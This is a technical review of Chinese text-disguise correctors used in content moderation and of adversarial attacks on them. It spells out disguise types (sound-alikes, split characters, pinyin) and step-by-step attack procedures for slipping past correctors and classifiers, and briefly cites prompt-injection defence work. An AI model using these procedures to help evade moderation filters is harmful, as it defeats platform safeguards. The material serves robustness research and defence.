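In 2020, Li and colleagues built TextShield's corrector as a translation program that turns disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. They illustrate it with 洁身自好远离堵搏, "keep your nose clean, keep away from gambling". The program restores the sentence as follows:

1. An encoder goes through the sentence one character at a time and produces a vector hⱼ for each position j. The vector reflects the character at that position and the ones before it.
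2. A decoder writes the output one character at a time. Before it writes character i, it compares its current state with every hⱼ and turns the comparisons into weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1.
3. It mixes the encoder's vectors in those proportions, a step that researchers call attention: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ
4. From cᵢ, its own state and the character it has just written, it estimates the probability of every possible next character.

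The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of these estimates:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

A beam search looks for the output with the highest product. The output ends when the decoder writes an end marker, so its length *m* need not match the input's. Attention makes this change in length practical. The decoder can put most of its weight on both parts of the split form 贝者 when it writes 赌, and almost none on the dot when it restores 赌·博. Most characters in a disguised message are already correct, so Li and colleagues also added a direct connection past the network's layers, which makes copying easy to learn.

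For each of their two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography, they generated two million pairs of disguised and original sentences. Half came from short film reviews on the website Douban, which gave the model more general language to learn from. The other half came from the 20,000 texts they had collected for the task, with about 50 disguised versions of each.

To make the disguises, they adapted TextBugger, an attack program that finds and alters the English words that most influence a classifier. Their version inserts symbols, splits characters, converts words to pinyin, and swaps in sound-alikes, look-alikes or traditional characters. More than 98% of the real attacks that Li and colleagues examined fitted one of these six kinds. The program can also combine changes, as in 堵t搏, or misspell the pinyin, as in *du ob* for *du bo*.

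Two million examples exposed the model to far more disguised words than any collection of typos could. It reached its best performance quickly, within 20,000 training steps, but it corrected the program's disguises better than those of real users. The table shows the share of the necessary edits that the corrector removed, calculated from the published word error rates.

| Task | Disguises made by the program | Disguises made by users |
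|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 74% | 58% |
| Pornography | 72% | 42% |

Users' texts were also more heavily disguised to begin with, which may explain part of the gap. The gap may also arise because the scores on the program's disguises are too high. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of their data for testing, and if they split the pairs at random after generating them, most of the toxic test sentences would also have been in the training data with different disguises.

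The corrector handled sound-alike substitutions poorly. In users' texts, it repaired them less than half as often as insertions. Li and colleagues count 堵搏 as a look-alike, so the low repair rates apply most directly to swaps such as 赌伯, which keep only the sound.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but insertions are probably easier to correct than sound-alike substitutions because one rule, "delete stray symbols", covers most of them. That rule works even if the model has never seen the disguised word. To undo a sound-alike, the model has to know which character the writer replaced. TextShield's corrector receives no information about pronunciation, so it has to learn each pair of sound-alikes from examples.

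Misspelled pinyin was also difficult because pinyin can be misspelled in so many ways. Li and colleagues suggest a separate step that first repairs the pinyin and then converts it to characters.

Li and colleagues trained a separate corrector for each task, and a new style of disguise would require new pairs and more training. The corrector also adds computation for every message. Networks of this kind do worse on long texts.

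### Learning from the model's own errors

Li and colleagues trained the decoder with a shortcut that causes another problem. During training, the decoder always receives the correct previous character, even where it would have predicted a different one. This makes training faster and more stable, but in use the decoder has to continue from its own predictions. If it is correcting 远离堵搏 and has produced 远离都, it has to continue from an error that was never in its training input. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Feng and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any difference between the text a corrector is trained on and the text it is used on.

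PROTECT, a 2024 system from the same group, had already extended correction to pinyin, initials and split characters. It also supplied most of the test sets for its successor, LIMIT. Both are text-to-text models, which rewrite the whole sentence.

LIMIT starts from a Chinese version of T5, a language model that takes in one text and writes another. Feng and colleagues trained it further on 300,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia that they had corrupted with generated errors. The training pushes the model to represent a disguised sentence and its original with similar vectors, and wrong versions with more distant ones.

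The wrong versions come from the model itself. A beam search produces 12 of its most likely outputs, and the training program ranks them by how closely they match the original. Suppose the outputs for 远离堵搏 include 远离赌搏, which has one of the two characters right, and 远离堵车 ("keep away from traffic jams"), which has neither. The half-corrected version ranks higher. Write s_a for the similarity between the input's vector and that of the better output, and s_b for the similarity with the worse one. The ranking penalty is then

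max(0, γ + s_b − s_a)

where γ is a small margin, set to 0.01. If s_a is 0.80 and s_b is 0.82, the penalty is 0.03, and training adjusts the model to reverse the order. The penalty disappears once the better output leads by at least 0.01. The model therefore practises on errors that it really makes, and learns that some are worse than others.

LIMIT's other refinement applies when it writes the correction. For an input x, it chooses the output y with the highest score:

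score(y) = Σₜ [log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + α × sim(yₜ, x)]

The first term is the model's ordinary estimate for the next piece of text, yₜ. The second measures how similar that piece is to the input sentence. Feng and colleagues chose the weight α for each dataset from values between 0.3 and 0.7. The similarity term is meant to prevent over-correction, and in effect it acts partly as an error model. If training has brought the vectors for 堵搏 and 赌博 close together, the term scores 赌博 higher than a more common phrase such as "keep away from danger".

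The table compares LIMIT with the fully trained version of PROTECT. Feng and colleagues report the precision and F1 figures, and the recall figures are calculated from those.

| Disguise | PROTECT: precision | Recall | F1 | LIMIT: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | 90.2 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 90.2 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Initials | 84.8 | 43.7 | 57.7 | 69.8 | 58.2 | 63.5 |
| Split characters | 94.4 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
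| Mixed | 90.4 | 58.7 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Mixed, with insertions, deletions, swaps and odd symbols | 83.1 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 84.8 | 55.1 | 66.8 |

LIMIT has the higher F1 score on all five sets because it repairs more of the errors. On initials, however, it is less precise than PROTECT, and three in ten of its changes are wrong. The letters *db* could stand for 赌博, but also for 代表 ("represent") and many other words, and LIMIT apparently makes a change in more of these ambiguous cases than PROTECT does. PROTECT might therefore be the better choice for a moderation filter dealing with this kind of disguise.

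Learning from mistakes, the extra training that gives LIMIT its name, contributed least to restoration. LIMIT leads PROTECT by 10 points on the mixed set. The basic text-to-text model, without either refinement, accounts for 4 of those points, and the similarity term accounts for nearly all the rest. A developer who wants only better restoration could start with the similarity term, which doesn't require retraining the corrector, although the extra training seemed to help the classifier more.

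LIMIT also made fewer over-corrections than ordinary fine-tuning, at most 43 per 1,000 texts compared with at least 124. But its recall on the mixed set was 72.9%, so it missed or wrongly repaired more than a quarter of the errors.

Both systems need many examples. A version of PROTECT trained on only a small number scored 47.4 on the mixed set, compared with 71.2 after full training. This is a problem for a site facing a new kind of disguise, because it will have few examples at first.

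### Searching for known words

A moderation team usually knows many of the words it wants to find, and the oldest filters compare each message with a list of them. Some first convert both the message and the list to pinyin so that sound-alikes match, according to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026). If 赌博 is on the list, a pinyin filter that ignores tones catches 堵搏, but it also catches 独播 (*dúbō*), a normal word for showing a television series exclusively on one channel or site.

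C2TU, the system by Ma and colleagues that scored far above general-purpose correctors on disguised abuse, begins with this kind of search. It then uses a language model to reject false matches. Neither step requires training or a prompt.

**The homophone graph** records which characters sound alike. Each character is a point, and a link joins any two with the same pinyin, regardless of tone. A character with several pronunciations has links for all of them. The graph also links characters that sound alike in regional accents, whose speakers may not distinguish *n* from *l*, *zh* from *z*, *ch* from *c*, *sh* from *s*, or a final *-ng* from *-n*. Every character is linked to itself, so a disguise that changes only one character of a word still matches.

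The word list contains only the original spellings. Published lists of toxic words often include popular disguises, such as 辣鸡 for 垃圾 ("rubbish"), so Ma and colleagues converted these back to the originals and removed the duplicates. Otherwise, the program could treat 辣鸡 as an original spelling instead of correcting it to 垃圾.

**Matching** compares every run of characters in the message with listed words of the same length. A run matches if each of its characters is linked to the character in the same position in the listed word. In 远离堵搏, the two-character runs are 远离, 离堵 and 堵搏, and only 堵搏 matches 赌博. This step finds nearly all disguises of listed words, but it also produces many false matches. For example, 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*), slang for someone who argues for the sake of it. One-character words on the list produce especially many false matches, because every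 character with a similar sound matches.

**Filtering** decides which matches to accept. Write w for the characters in the message and l for the listed word. The language model estimates how probable each is between the text before it and the text after it, and C2TU calculates

D = log P(w | before, after) − log P(l | before, after)

A negative D means the listed word fits better. The program replaces the match with the most negative D, recalculates D for the other matches in the changed sentence, and repeats until no D is negative. The next table shows the rule applied to two sentences with invented probabilities.

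| Message | w | l | P(w) | P(l) | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 远离堵搏 ("keep away from gambling") | 堵搏 | 赌博 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | −16.8 | Replaced |
| 房间很干净 ("the room is clean") | 干净 | 杠精 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | +13.8 | Kept |

The rule treats the word as a unit, so two adjacent wrong characters cause no special difficulty. It also doesn't penalise changes. Simple-CSC's penalty for two sound-alike swaps was enough to leave 堵搏 uncorrected if the intended phrase had a probability of one in a million. In that case, D would be −6.9 for C2TU, and the program would restore the word. Having no penalty is less risky for C2TU because it only considers listed words.

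Ma and colleagues made two versions of the filter. The smaller one uses BERT. It hides each character of the word in turn, estimates that character's probability from the rest of the sentence, and averages the log probabilities. For 堵搏, it estimates the probability of 堵 with 搏 visible, then of 搏 with 堵 visible. For 赌博, it estimates each character's probability with the other correct character visible, which makes both much more likely.

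The larger version uses a large language model, which normally estimates a word only from the text before it. That would be a problem in a phrase such as 他们独播的剧, "the series they show exclusively", where the word for "series" comes last. The solution is to score the whole sentence. If X is the original message and X′ is the message with the listed word put in, the definition of conditional probability gives

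P(w | before, after) = P(X) / P(before, after)

P(l | before, after) = P(X′) / P(before, after)

The denominators are the same and cancel out, which leaves

D = log P(X) − log P(X′)

In tests, this was clearly more accurate than using only the text before the word. Recalculating after each replacement also helped, because each repair leaves fewer errors in the context for the remaining decisions.

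### What the filter adds

The table gives character-level scores for matching alone and for both versions of C2TU. The large language model is Baichuan2-7B.

| Method | ToxiCloakCN: precision | Recall | F1 | COLD: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 9.7 | 77.8 | 17.3 | 87.4 |
| C2TU with BERT | 83.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| C2TU with Baichuan2-7B | 90.4 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 93.3 |

On ToxiCloakCN, matching alone changed about 19% of the characters that were already right, which would make most messages hard to read. The filter reduced this to 0.2%, about the same as Simple-CSC. C2TU restored 64% of the disguised characters, compared with 30% for Simple-CSC. Its sentence-level F1 score was 70.0 on ToxiCloakCN and 88.5 on COLD, while Simple-CSC scored 41.3 and 57.4.

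Filtering lowers recall somewhat because the language model rejects a few correct matches along with the false ones. Even without the filter, matching restored only 77.8% of the disguised characters in ToxiCloakCN, though it changed 92.7% of them. Where it changed a character but did not restore the original, it had chosen the wrong listed word. For example, 女省 matched both the original 女生 ("girl") and 女性 ("women") because 省 has two pronunciations, *shěng* and *xǐng*.

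The human check of 200 texts allows for such near misses. The raters found no disguises left in 89% of the larger version's outputs and 84% of the BERT version's, compared with 77% for Simple-CSC. The larger version's 12-point lead over Simple-CSC is smaller than its 18-point lead in exactly restored texts. Exact scoring favours a program that picks its answers from the list of original words. The human check may also favour it slightly, because the raters had seen that list.

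Ma and colleagues also tried other language models as the filter on ToxiCloakCN.

| Language model | Disguises detected: F1 | Disguises corrected: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-7B | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 70.2 |

The newer Qwen3.5 models are better at detecting disguises but more often choose the wrong replacement. Ma and colleagues conclude that the combination of matching and filtering matters more than the choice of language model. The figures support this for models of similar size, since all five score well above the 43.8 that Simple-CSC reaches with a larger model, but they don't rule out a gain from a much larger one. The best models of 2026 restore almost every character in disguised scam messages, but many commercial services don't provide the sentence probabilities that C2TU needs.

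Ma and colleagues adapted the method to look-alike characters by replacing the homophone graph with a graph of similar shapes and leaving everything else unchanged. The larger version restored 94.9% of texts exactly and the BERT version 90.0%, compared with 67.9% for Simple-CSC. These scores may be somewhat inflated if the library of similar characters used to build the graph also supplied the substitutions.

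C2TU was faster than Simple-CSC with the same language model because it only scores sentences and doesn't write new ones. But the work grows quickly with the number of matches. A message with ten matches can require 55 comparisons, since the program may make ten replacements and recalculate the remaining matches after each one. One-character entries therefore slow the program down as well as causing false matches.

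C2TU can't repair split characters, emoji or anything else that changes the length of the text. LIMIT can repair split characters but has no word list to guide it. A developer could run a text-to-text corrector first and C2TU second, but any mistakes by the first program would affect the second. Users of C2TU need permission from Ma and colleagues, who have promised to refuse government agencies and companies closely affiliated with governments.

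### Shared generators and word lists

These results would be more convincing if the test data were more independent of the training data. The same program generated the disguises in TextShield's training data and in its artificial test, and TextShield's corrector did worse on disguises by real users. JioNLP likewise generated the disguises in both SCOPE's fine-tuning posts and its test texts. A corrector can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to the program, such as which of several sound-alikes it uses most often.

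C2TU has no training data, so it can't learn those habits. Its advantage is a word list that contained every word JioNLP had disguised, and no real site could expect to have such a complete list.

On COLD, matching alone, with no language model, had an F1 score of 87.4, compared with 69.3 for Simple-CSC. Adding the filter raised the score only to 93.3, so most of C2TU's lead on COLD comes from having the right list. On ToxiCloakCN, the list would have been of little use without the filter.

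The restoration rates give a rough idea of how complete a list has to be. With a complete list, C2TU restored 64% of the disguised characters in ToxiCloakCN. With only half of the disguised words listed, it would restore about 32%, hardly more than the 30% that Simple-CSC restored with no list. On COLD, where the rates were 88% and 54%, the list would need to cover about 62% of the disguised words to match Simple-CSC. Both estimates assume that the missing words are as hard to restore as the others.

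Fine-tuned SCOPE's result is some evidence that the list does not explain everything. The model had also seen many of the test's disguised words in training, but it scored only 11.7 on ToxiCloakCN, while C2TU with BERT, a model of similar size, scored 65.8. The suspected scoring fault may have lowered SCOPE's result, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Ma and colleagues had built the homophone graph for each collection from that collection's characters, which might have given C2TU an unfair advantage. They therefore tested two larger graphs on ToxiCloakCN. One combined the graphs for both collections and had 4,374 characters. The other covered 20,992 characters, the main block of Chinese characters in Unicode. C2TU's F1 score for correction was 74.7 with each larger graph, compared with 75.0 with the original.

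So the method doesn't depend on a graph made for the test, and the filter can handle the extra false matches from a larger graph. But all three tests used the same word list, so the experiment doesn't address the more serious objection. A better test would take the word list from one source and the disguised words from another.

They also reply that sounds change more slowly than slang. Chinese has a limited stock of characters with fairly stable pronunciations, so the homophone graph should rarely need updating, and only the list has to keep up with new words. This is an advantage over collecting disguised spellings one by one. The graph for ToxiCloakCN has about 39 links per character, so one entry for a two-character word covers roughly 1,500 spellings. Once a site adds 赌博, the entry also covers 堵搏, 赌伯 and homophone spellings nobody has used before.

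If people start calling a gambling site by a harmless-sounding nickname, though, C2TU has nothing to restore until a moderator notices the name and adds it to the list. A nickname that is also a common word, such as the name of a fruit, would be even harder to handle, because the program compares only spellings and can't tell whether the writer means the fruit or the site.

C2TU's narrow focus benefits ordinary users. Yang and colleagues note that many people on Chinese social media alter spellings to save time or be more expressive, not to deceive a filter. TextShield and LIMIT learn to turn unusual spellings into standard ones in general, so they may rewrite this harmless slang too. C2TU changes a spelling only if it sounds like a listed word that fits the sentence better.

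Texts disguised by real users would be a fairer test of all these systems. In 2025, Guo and colleagues published 500 such posts from the social media platform RedNote, sorted into four kinds of sound-based disguise. Sound-based disguise is the kind that C2TU was built for and that TextShield's corrector handled worst. Because users rather than JioNLP chose the words and the spellings, the posts would also show how many disguised words an existing list misses.

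## How an attacker can target the corrector

Posts that people disguised before a corrector went into use show how well it handles existing habits, but not how well it handles the new disguises people try once 堵搏 stops getting through. In published tests, one or two well-chosen changes made good correctors fail on most sentences. One purpose-trained corrector blocked most ready-made disguises, but let through roughly twice as many when the attack program could test them on it first.

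### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can alter a text until it fools an undefended classifier, then hope that it also fools the defended one. This transfer attack favours the defender, because the attacker did not choose the changes to get past the corrector.

Other attackers can submit texts to the whole pipeline and see its output. They don't need to know that it contains a corrector. If the corrector restores 堵搏 to 赌博, the label stays the same, so they drop that spelling and try another. The search is faster if the output includes a confidence score, because a fall from 98% to 80% shows that a change helped even though the label is the same. However, most users of a website see only whether their message appeared.

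An attacker with access to the corrector's internals can calculate where its predictions are least confident. Many correctors are public, so the attacker may have downloaded the same one. A similar model might also be enough. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies programs that clean up manipulated images before classification, and reports that attacks built against one small stand-in program also worked against others of the same family. Many Chinese correctors are similar to each other too, as versions of BERT trained on the SIGHAN texts and Wang271K, but nobody seems to have tested whether an attack on one works on the others.

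*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer counts and they must test it against a new attack.

### Five ways to fail

The table sorts a corrector's possible failures by outcome. The last column shows how far researchers have measured each one in Chinese.

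| Outcome | Example | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| The error goes unnoticed | 远离堵搏 stays as it is | Correctors under attack |
| The corrector chooses another wrong character | 远离堵搏 → 远离堵车 | Correctors under attack |
| One error spoils the context for another | 搏 makes 赌 look unlikely, and 堵 makes 博 look unlikely | Natural typos only |
| The repair lies outside the edits the corrector can make | 远离贝者博 stays as it is | Generated disguises, and an attack on a whole pipeline |
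| Harmless text comes out looking harmful | 今天堵车 → 今天赌车 | Over-correction of ordinary text, but not under attack |

*CRASpell* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2022) has the best figures on how extra typos spoil the context a corrector relies on. It compares four correctors on the whole SIGHAN 2015 test set and on the sentences with several typos, which contain 284 of the 704 errors. BERT restored 79% of all errors but only 67% of those in sentences with several typos, which implies that it restored about 87% of those in sentences with a single typo. For Soft-Masked BERT, SpellGCN and PLOME, the same calculation gives gaps of 15 to 19 percentage points between the two groups. BERT's precision hardly changed, so the extra typos mostly made it miss errors rather than make wrong changes.

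Those errors were accidental, but an attacker can deliberately put two in the same word, as in 堵搏. In *Driving Chinese Spelling Correction from a Fine-Grained Perspective* (2025), Liu, Wu and Zhao sorted errors into six types and found that several typos together still caused trouble for both BERT-type correctors and large language models. They note that such errors are rare in the usual training data.

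Errors outside a corrector's range take less skill to exploit. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written English commands, gives the example of "st@ove" for "stove". A spell checker may split this into pieces that don't clearly match any word, and leave it unchanged. A strict Chinese corrector similarly misses the split character in 贝者博. An attacker can exploit this without any calculation, just by noticing that split characters get through.

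The same study shows how a spell checker can damage a valid command without any attack. If its vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan", it may change "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray". An attacker could provoke such errors by writing harmless messages that the corrector turns into harmful ones, in order to discredit the filter rather than get past it. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on programs that detect manipulated text. It alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label, and a person who compares the two begins to distrust them. No comparable test of a Chinese corrector seems to exist.

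### Attacking correctors in order to train them

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, attacked three correctors to find their weak spots and then trained them on the results. Their attack uses the corrector's logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible character before converting them into probabilities. Write oᵢ(r) for the logit of character r at position i, and yᵢ for the right character. The positional score is

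sᵢ = oᵢ(yᵢ) − max oᵢ(r), where r is any character other than yᵢ

This score is the margin by which the corrector favours the right character over the strongest alternative. A large score means the corrector has high confidence in the right character, and a score near zero means it nearly output a different one. If the score is negative, the corrector outputs the wrong character.

The attack proceeds as follows:

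1. Run the corrector on the sentence. If the output is already wrong, leave the sentence as it is.
2. Calculate the score at every position and take the lowest, skipping positions that already hold a wrong character.
3. Look up the confusion set of the character at that position, and put in the member with the highest logit.
4. Run the corrector again. Stop if its output is now wrong or if the sentence has used up its allowance of changes. Otherwise, return to step 2.

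Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corrector receives 远离赌博. At the third position, 赌 has a logit of 9 and the next-highest character has 6, so the score is the difference, 3. The scores at the other positions are 8, 9 and 5, so the attack starts with 赌, which has the lowest. If the confusion set for 赌 contains 堵 with a logit of 6 and 睹 with a logit of 2, the attack substitutes 堵, because the corrector is more likely to leave a character unchanged if it already gives that character a fairly high logit. If the corrector restores 赌 and the allowance permits a second change, the attack recalculates the scores and may then replace 博.

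The number of changes allowed depends on λ, a proportion of the sentence's length. In the tests, λ was 0.02, which under the published rule allows one change in a sentence of fewer than 50 characters and two in a sentence of 50 to 99. The SIGHAN 2015 sentences average 31 characters, so most of them could gain only one error.

That lowered the scores sharply. The table shows sentence-level correction F1 scores on SIGHAN 2015 for the ordinary correctors and after each stage of extra training.

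| Corrector | Ordinary: before attack | After attack | Pre-trained: before attack | After attack | Pre-trained and adversarially trained: before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.4 | 13.7 | 78.0 | 26.9 | 78.2 | 36.0 |
| SpellGCN | 71.5 | 17.4 | 77.7 | 25.2 | 77.8 | 25.2 |
| Soft-Masked BERT | 69.6 | 5.3 | 74.5 | 6.5 | 73.8 | 11.4 |

The sentence-level detection scores help explain what went wrong. After the attack they were 25.1 for BERT, 18.8 for SpellGCN and 15.5 for Soft-Masked BERT. If the detection and correction scores use the same counts of changed and faulty sentences, as is usual, BERT chose the right replacements in 55% of the sentences where it had found the errors, down from 98% before the attack. SpellGCN still chose correctly in 93% of such sentences, and Soft-Masked BERT in only 34%. SpellGCN's failures were therefore almost all in finding the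 errors, while Soft-Masked BERT often found them and then miscorrected them.

Some of the drop may come from errors that no corrector could detect. Confusion sets contain pairs such as 他 ("he") and 她 ("she"), which sound the same, and changing "he is tall" to "she is tall" produces another valid sentence. Because the attack picks the most plausible substitute, it probably produces such sentences more often than random typing errors would. They are less useful for disguising a message, since human readers would also assume the substituted word was intended.

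The extra training had two stages, pre-training and adversarial training. For pre-training, Li, Zhang and colleagues took about nine million sentences from Wikipedia and the social media site Weibo and replaced a quarter of the characters, mostly with members of their confusion sets. For adversarial training, which followed the usual fine-tuning, they ran the attack on the training sentences and gradually added the results to the training data. Together, the two stages raised BERT's score under attack by 22.3 points, 13.2 of which came from pre-training. Adversarial training did not improve SpellGCN's correction score on SIGHAN 2015.

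Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy on ordinary typos. Compared with pre-training alone, it lowered BERT's score by 0.9 points on SIGHAN 2013 and 1.8 on SIGHAN 2014, and raised it by 0.2 on SIGHAN 2015. But an attack of the kind used in training still cut the score of even the best corrector in the table by more than half.

Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT was the most robust of the three, and suggested that the components added to the other two might make them fit the training data too closely. But their average for BERT includes the versions with extra training. Without that training, BERT lost 49.8 points and SpellGCN lost 49.4, averaged over detection and correction on all three test sets. BERT's advantage over SpellGCN seems to come from how much it gained from the extra training rather than from its original design.

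These tests did not include a classifier. An attack counted as successful if any character in the output was wrong, even in a word that didn't affect the label. Fewer errors would help someone trying to get past a gambling filter, because the error has to survive correction and also change the classifier's decision. But they can make more than one change in a short message.

### Attacking the corrector and classifier together

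The 2020 TextShield paper still contains the most detailed test of a complete Chinese pipeline. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who could submit texts and see the classifier's confidence, but not the internals of the classifier or the corrector. Their adapted version of TextBugger used changes in confidence to find the most important words, then replaced each with whichever disguise worked best. It could make at most four changes, and the result had to score at least 0.75 on a Baidu model for similarity in meaning to the original.

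In the adaptive attack, every trial text passed through the corrector before the classifier, so the search dropped disguises that the corrector could undo. Each pipeline was attacked on 2,000 texts that it had labelled correctly beforehand.

For the transfer attack, Li and colleagues collected 1,000 disguised texts that had fooled the undefended classifier and submitted them to the defended versions. The table shows the results for TextCNN on the abuse task. Its middle column is an estimate that makes the two attacks easier to compare.

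| Defence | Transfer attack success rate | Estimated share of all texts | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% by selection | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 74.9% | 64.4% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | 92.9% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Purpose-trained corrector | 21.9% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Sound and shape features, no corrector | 37.1% | 31.9% | 62.2% |
| Purpose-trained corrector with those features | 8.8% | 7.6% | 21.9% |

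The general-purpose correctors gave little protection. Pycorrector lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by only 3 percentage points, while the purpose-trained corrector lowered it by 48.5 points. Adding information about each character's sound and shape to the classifier lowered it by another 15.6 points.

The published transfer and adaptive rates are not strictly comparable because they were measured on different texts. The transfer test used only texts whose disguises had already worked on the undefended classifier, while the adaptive test started from ordinary texts, including some that can't be disguised successfully. This difference explains why TextCorrector's transfer rate is higher than its adaptive rate, even though the adaptive attacker knows about the defence.

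Each estimate in the middle column is the transfer rate multiplied by 0.86, the success rate against the undefended classifier. This assumes that a disguise that fails without a defence would also fail with one. On this basis, TextCorrector's two rates are nearly equal. When the attack could take the corrector into account, it succeeded about twice as often against the purpose-trained corrector and nearly three times as often against the combination with sound and shape features.

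A smaller difference is that the transfer test included texts that the pipeline mislabelled before anyone disguised them, while the adaptive test left them out. Pycorrector's pipeline mislabelled 9.4% of the original texts in the transfer test, so some of the 74.9% may reflect damage by the corrector itself. The purpose-trained corrector's pipeline mislabelled only 0.6% of the originals, too few to matter much.

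With the purpose-trained corrector alone, the adaptive attack succeeded on 37.5% to 54.8% of texts, depending on the classifier and task. Adding sound and shape features lowered this to between 21.9% and 33.9%, depending also on how the classifier combined them. For BiLSTM on the pornography task, the corrector and the features each let through about 55% of attacks when used alone, but together they let through 25% to 29%, so they must have blocked partly different disguises.

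Li and colleagues expected the defence to make attacks more laborious. It stopped many attacks, but those that succeeded against TextCNN with both defences needed an average of 1.9 altered words and 63 queries, compared with 2.2 words and 66 queries without a defence. This seems to be because the remaining successes came mostly from longer texts, which the corrector handles badly.

Both the ordinary TextCNN and the defended versions were more sensitive to text disguised with pinyin spellings than to text disguised with inserted symbols.

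The test favoured the defence in several ways. The attack adapted by choosing among the same six kinds of disguise that the corrector had trained on, but it could not invent a new one, as a person can. Research on other defences suggests that this limit matters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a study of hidden instructions that hijack language models, found that training on generated attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. The attacker in the TextShield test also had no access to the corrector's internals, and Li and colleagues left attacks with such access to future work.

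Other features of the test favoured the attack. It allowed sixty queries, with a confidence score after each, which is more than most users of a website could obtain. The similarity threshold also relies on a model's estimate, so some of the successful texts may have been hard for people to read. Pruthi and colleagues checked this in their English tests, where people judged that 48 of 50 misspelled film reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

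### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack succeeds on 37.5% of the texts that a pipeline had labelled correctly, the pipeline still labels the other 62.5% correctly. But the search tried only about 60 versions of each of those texts, and one of the untried versions may well succeed. If every character in a 40-character message has ten similar characters, there are more than 900 million ways to change exactly four of them.

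Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, state the point formally. Write B(x) for the set of all permitted disguises of a text x, including x itself. For a pipeline with corrector c and classifier f, the quantity of interest is

robust accuracy = the share of texts for which f(c(x′)) = y for **every** x′ in B(x)

An attack program a picks a single disguise a(x) from that set, so a test with it measures

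accuracy under attack = the share of texts for which f(c(a(x))) = y

If a pipeline labels every disguise of a text x correctly, it also labels the attack's disguise a(x) correctly. Robust accuracy can therefore never be higher than accuracy under attack, and it can be much lower. A better search for disguises can only bring measured accuracy under attack closer to robust accuracy.

One type of English corrector protected classifiers much less well when the attacker could make more edits. Pruthi and colleagues attacked their word recogniser and a BERT classifier as one pipeline, and accuracy on film reviews was 75.0% with one letter edit per sentence and 68.0% with two. Jones and colleagues retrained the same kind of recogniser but allowed one edit in every word, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 53.2%. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy fell from 78.2% without an attack to 35.3%. They think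 the true figure is lower still, because their search covered only a tiny part of the possible edits.

An attacker also benefits from a corrector with high sensitivity, Pruthi and colleagues' measure of how many distinct outputs it produces. For classifiers that can distinguish every spelling, their recogniser's sensitivity was 30.3% when it passed unknown words through unchanged and 11.3% when it replaced them with the neutral word "a". A Chinese corrector that leaves a doubtful character in place resembles the version that passed unknown words through. If it leaves 堵搏, 赌伯 and 堵伯 unchanged, the attacker has three chances to fool the classifier.

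Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the possible outputs to so few that they could check them all. Their method groups words that share a possible misspelling and replaces each word with the most common member of its group. Most sentences then have fewer than nine possible outputs, however many ways there are to misspell them. Robust accuracy averaged 71.3%, which is exact for the permitted edits rather than an upper bound. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary text, from 86.2% for plain BERT to 76.1%.

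A Chinese version could convert every character to toneless pinyin. Swapping one exact sound-alike for another would then not change the classifier's input, provided the conversion chose the same reading for both. But the classifier would confuse 赌博 with 独播, as a pinyin word filter does.

Research on image classifiers provides the longest record of defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences were incorrect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences, starting from reasons why that defence might fail.

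Input purification has also proved weaker when tested with later attacks. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure, a program that removes an attacker's changes from images, had an accuracy under attack of 71.29% in its original tests. A later attack lowered the figure to 51.13%, and the attack in *ADBM* lowered it to 45.83%, although the program had not changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a standard set of attacks succeeded at most 52% of the time against another image defence, while an attack designed for that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

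The size of the gap depends on the defence, so these figures can't predict how well a Chinese corrector would do. They are still a reason not to credit the corrector for a low attack success rate in one test, because the attack may have been weak or contained a programming error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting a text as safe only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of messages, with no overlap, the combined success rate is 80%.

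### Recent attacks and the missing test

Two recent attacks on Chinese text classification target the classifier itself rather than the corrector. The attack in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm* (Xia and Zhang, 2025) lowered the accuracy of TextCNN, TextRNN and BERT by at least 63.84 percentage points. *AdaptiveWordBug* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods against a Chinese BERT and ChatGPT.

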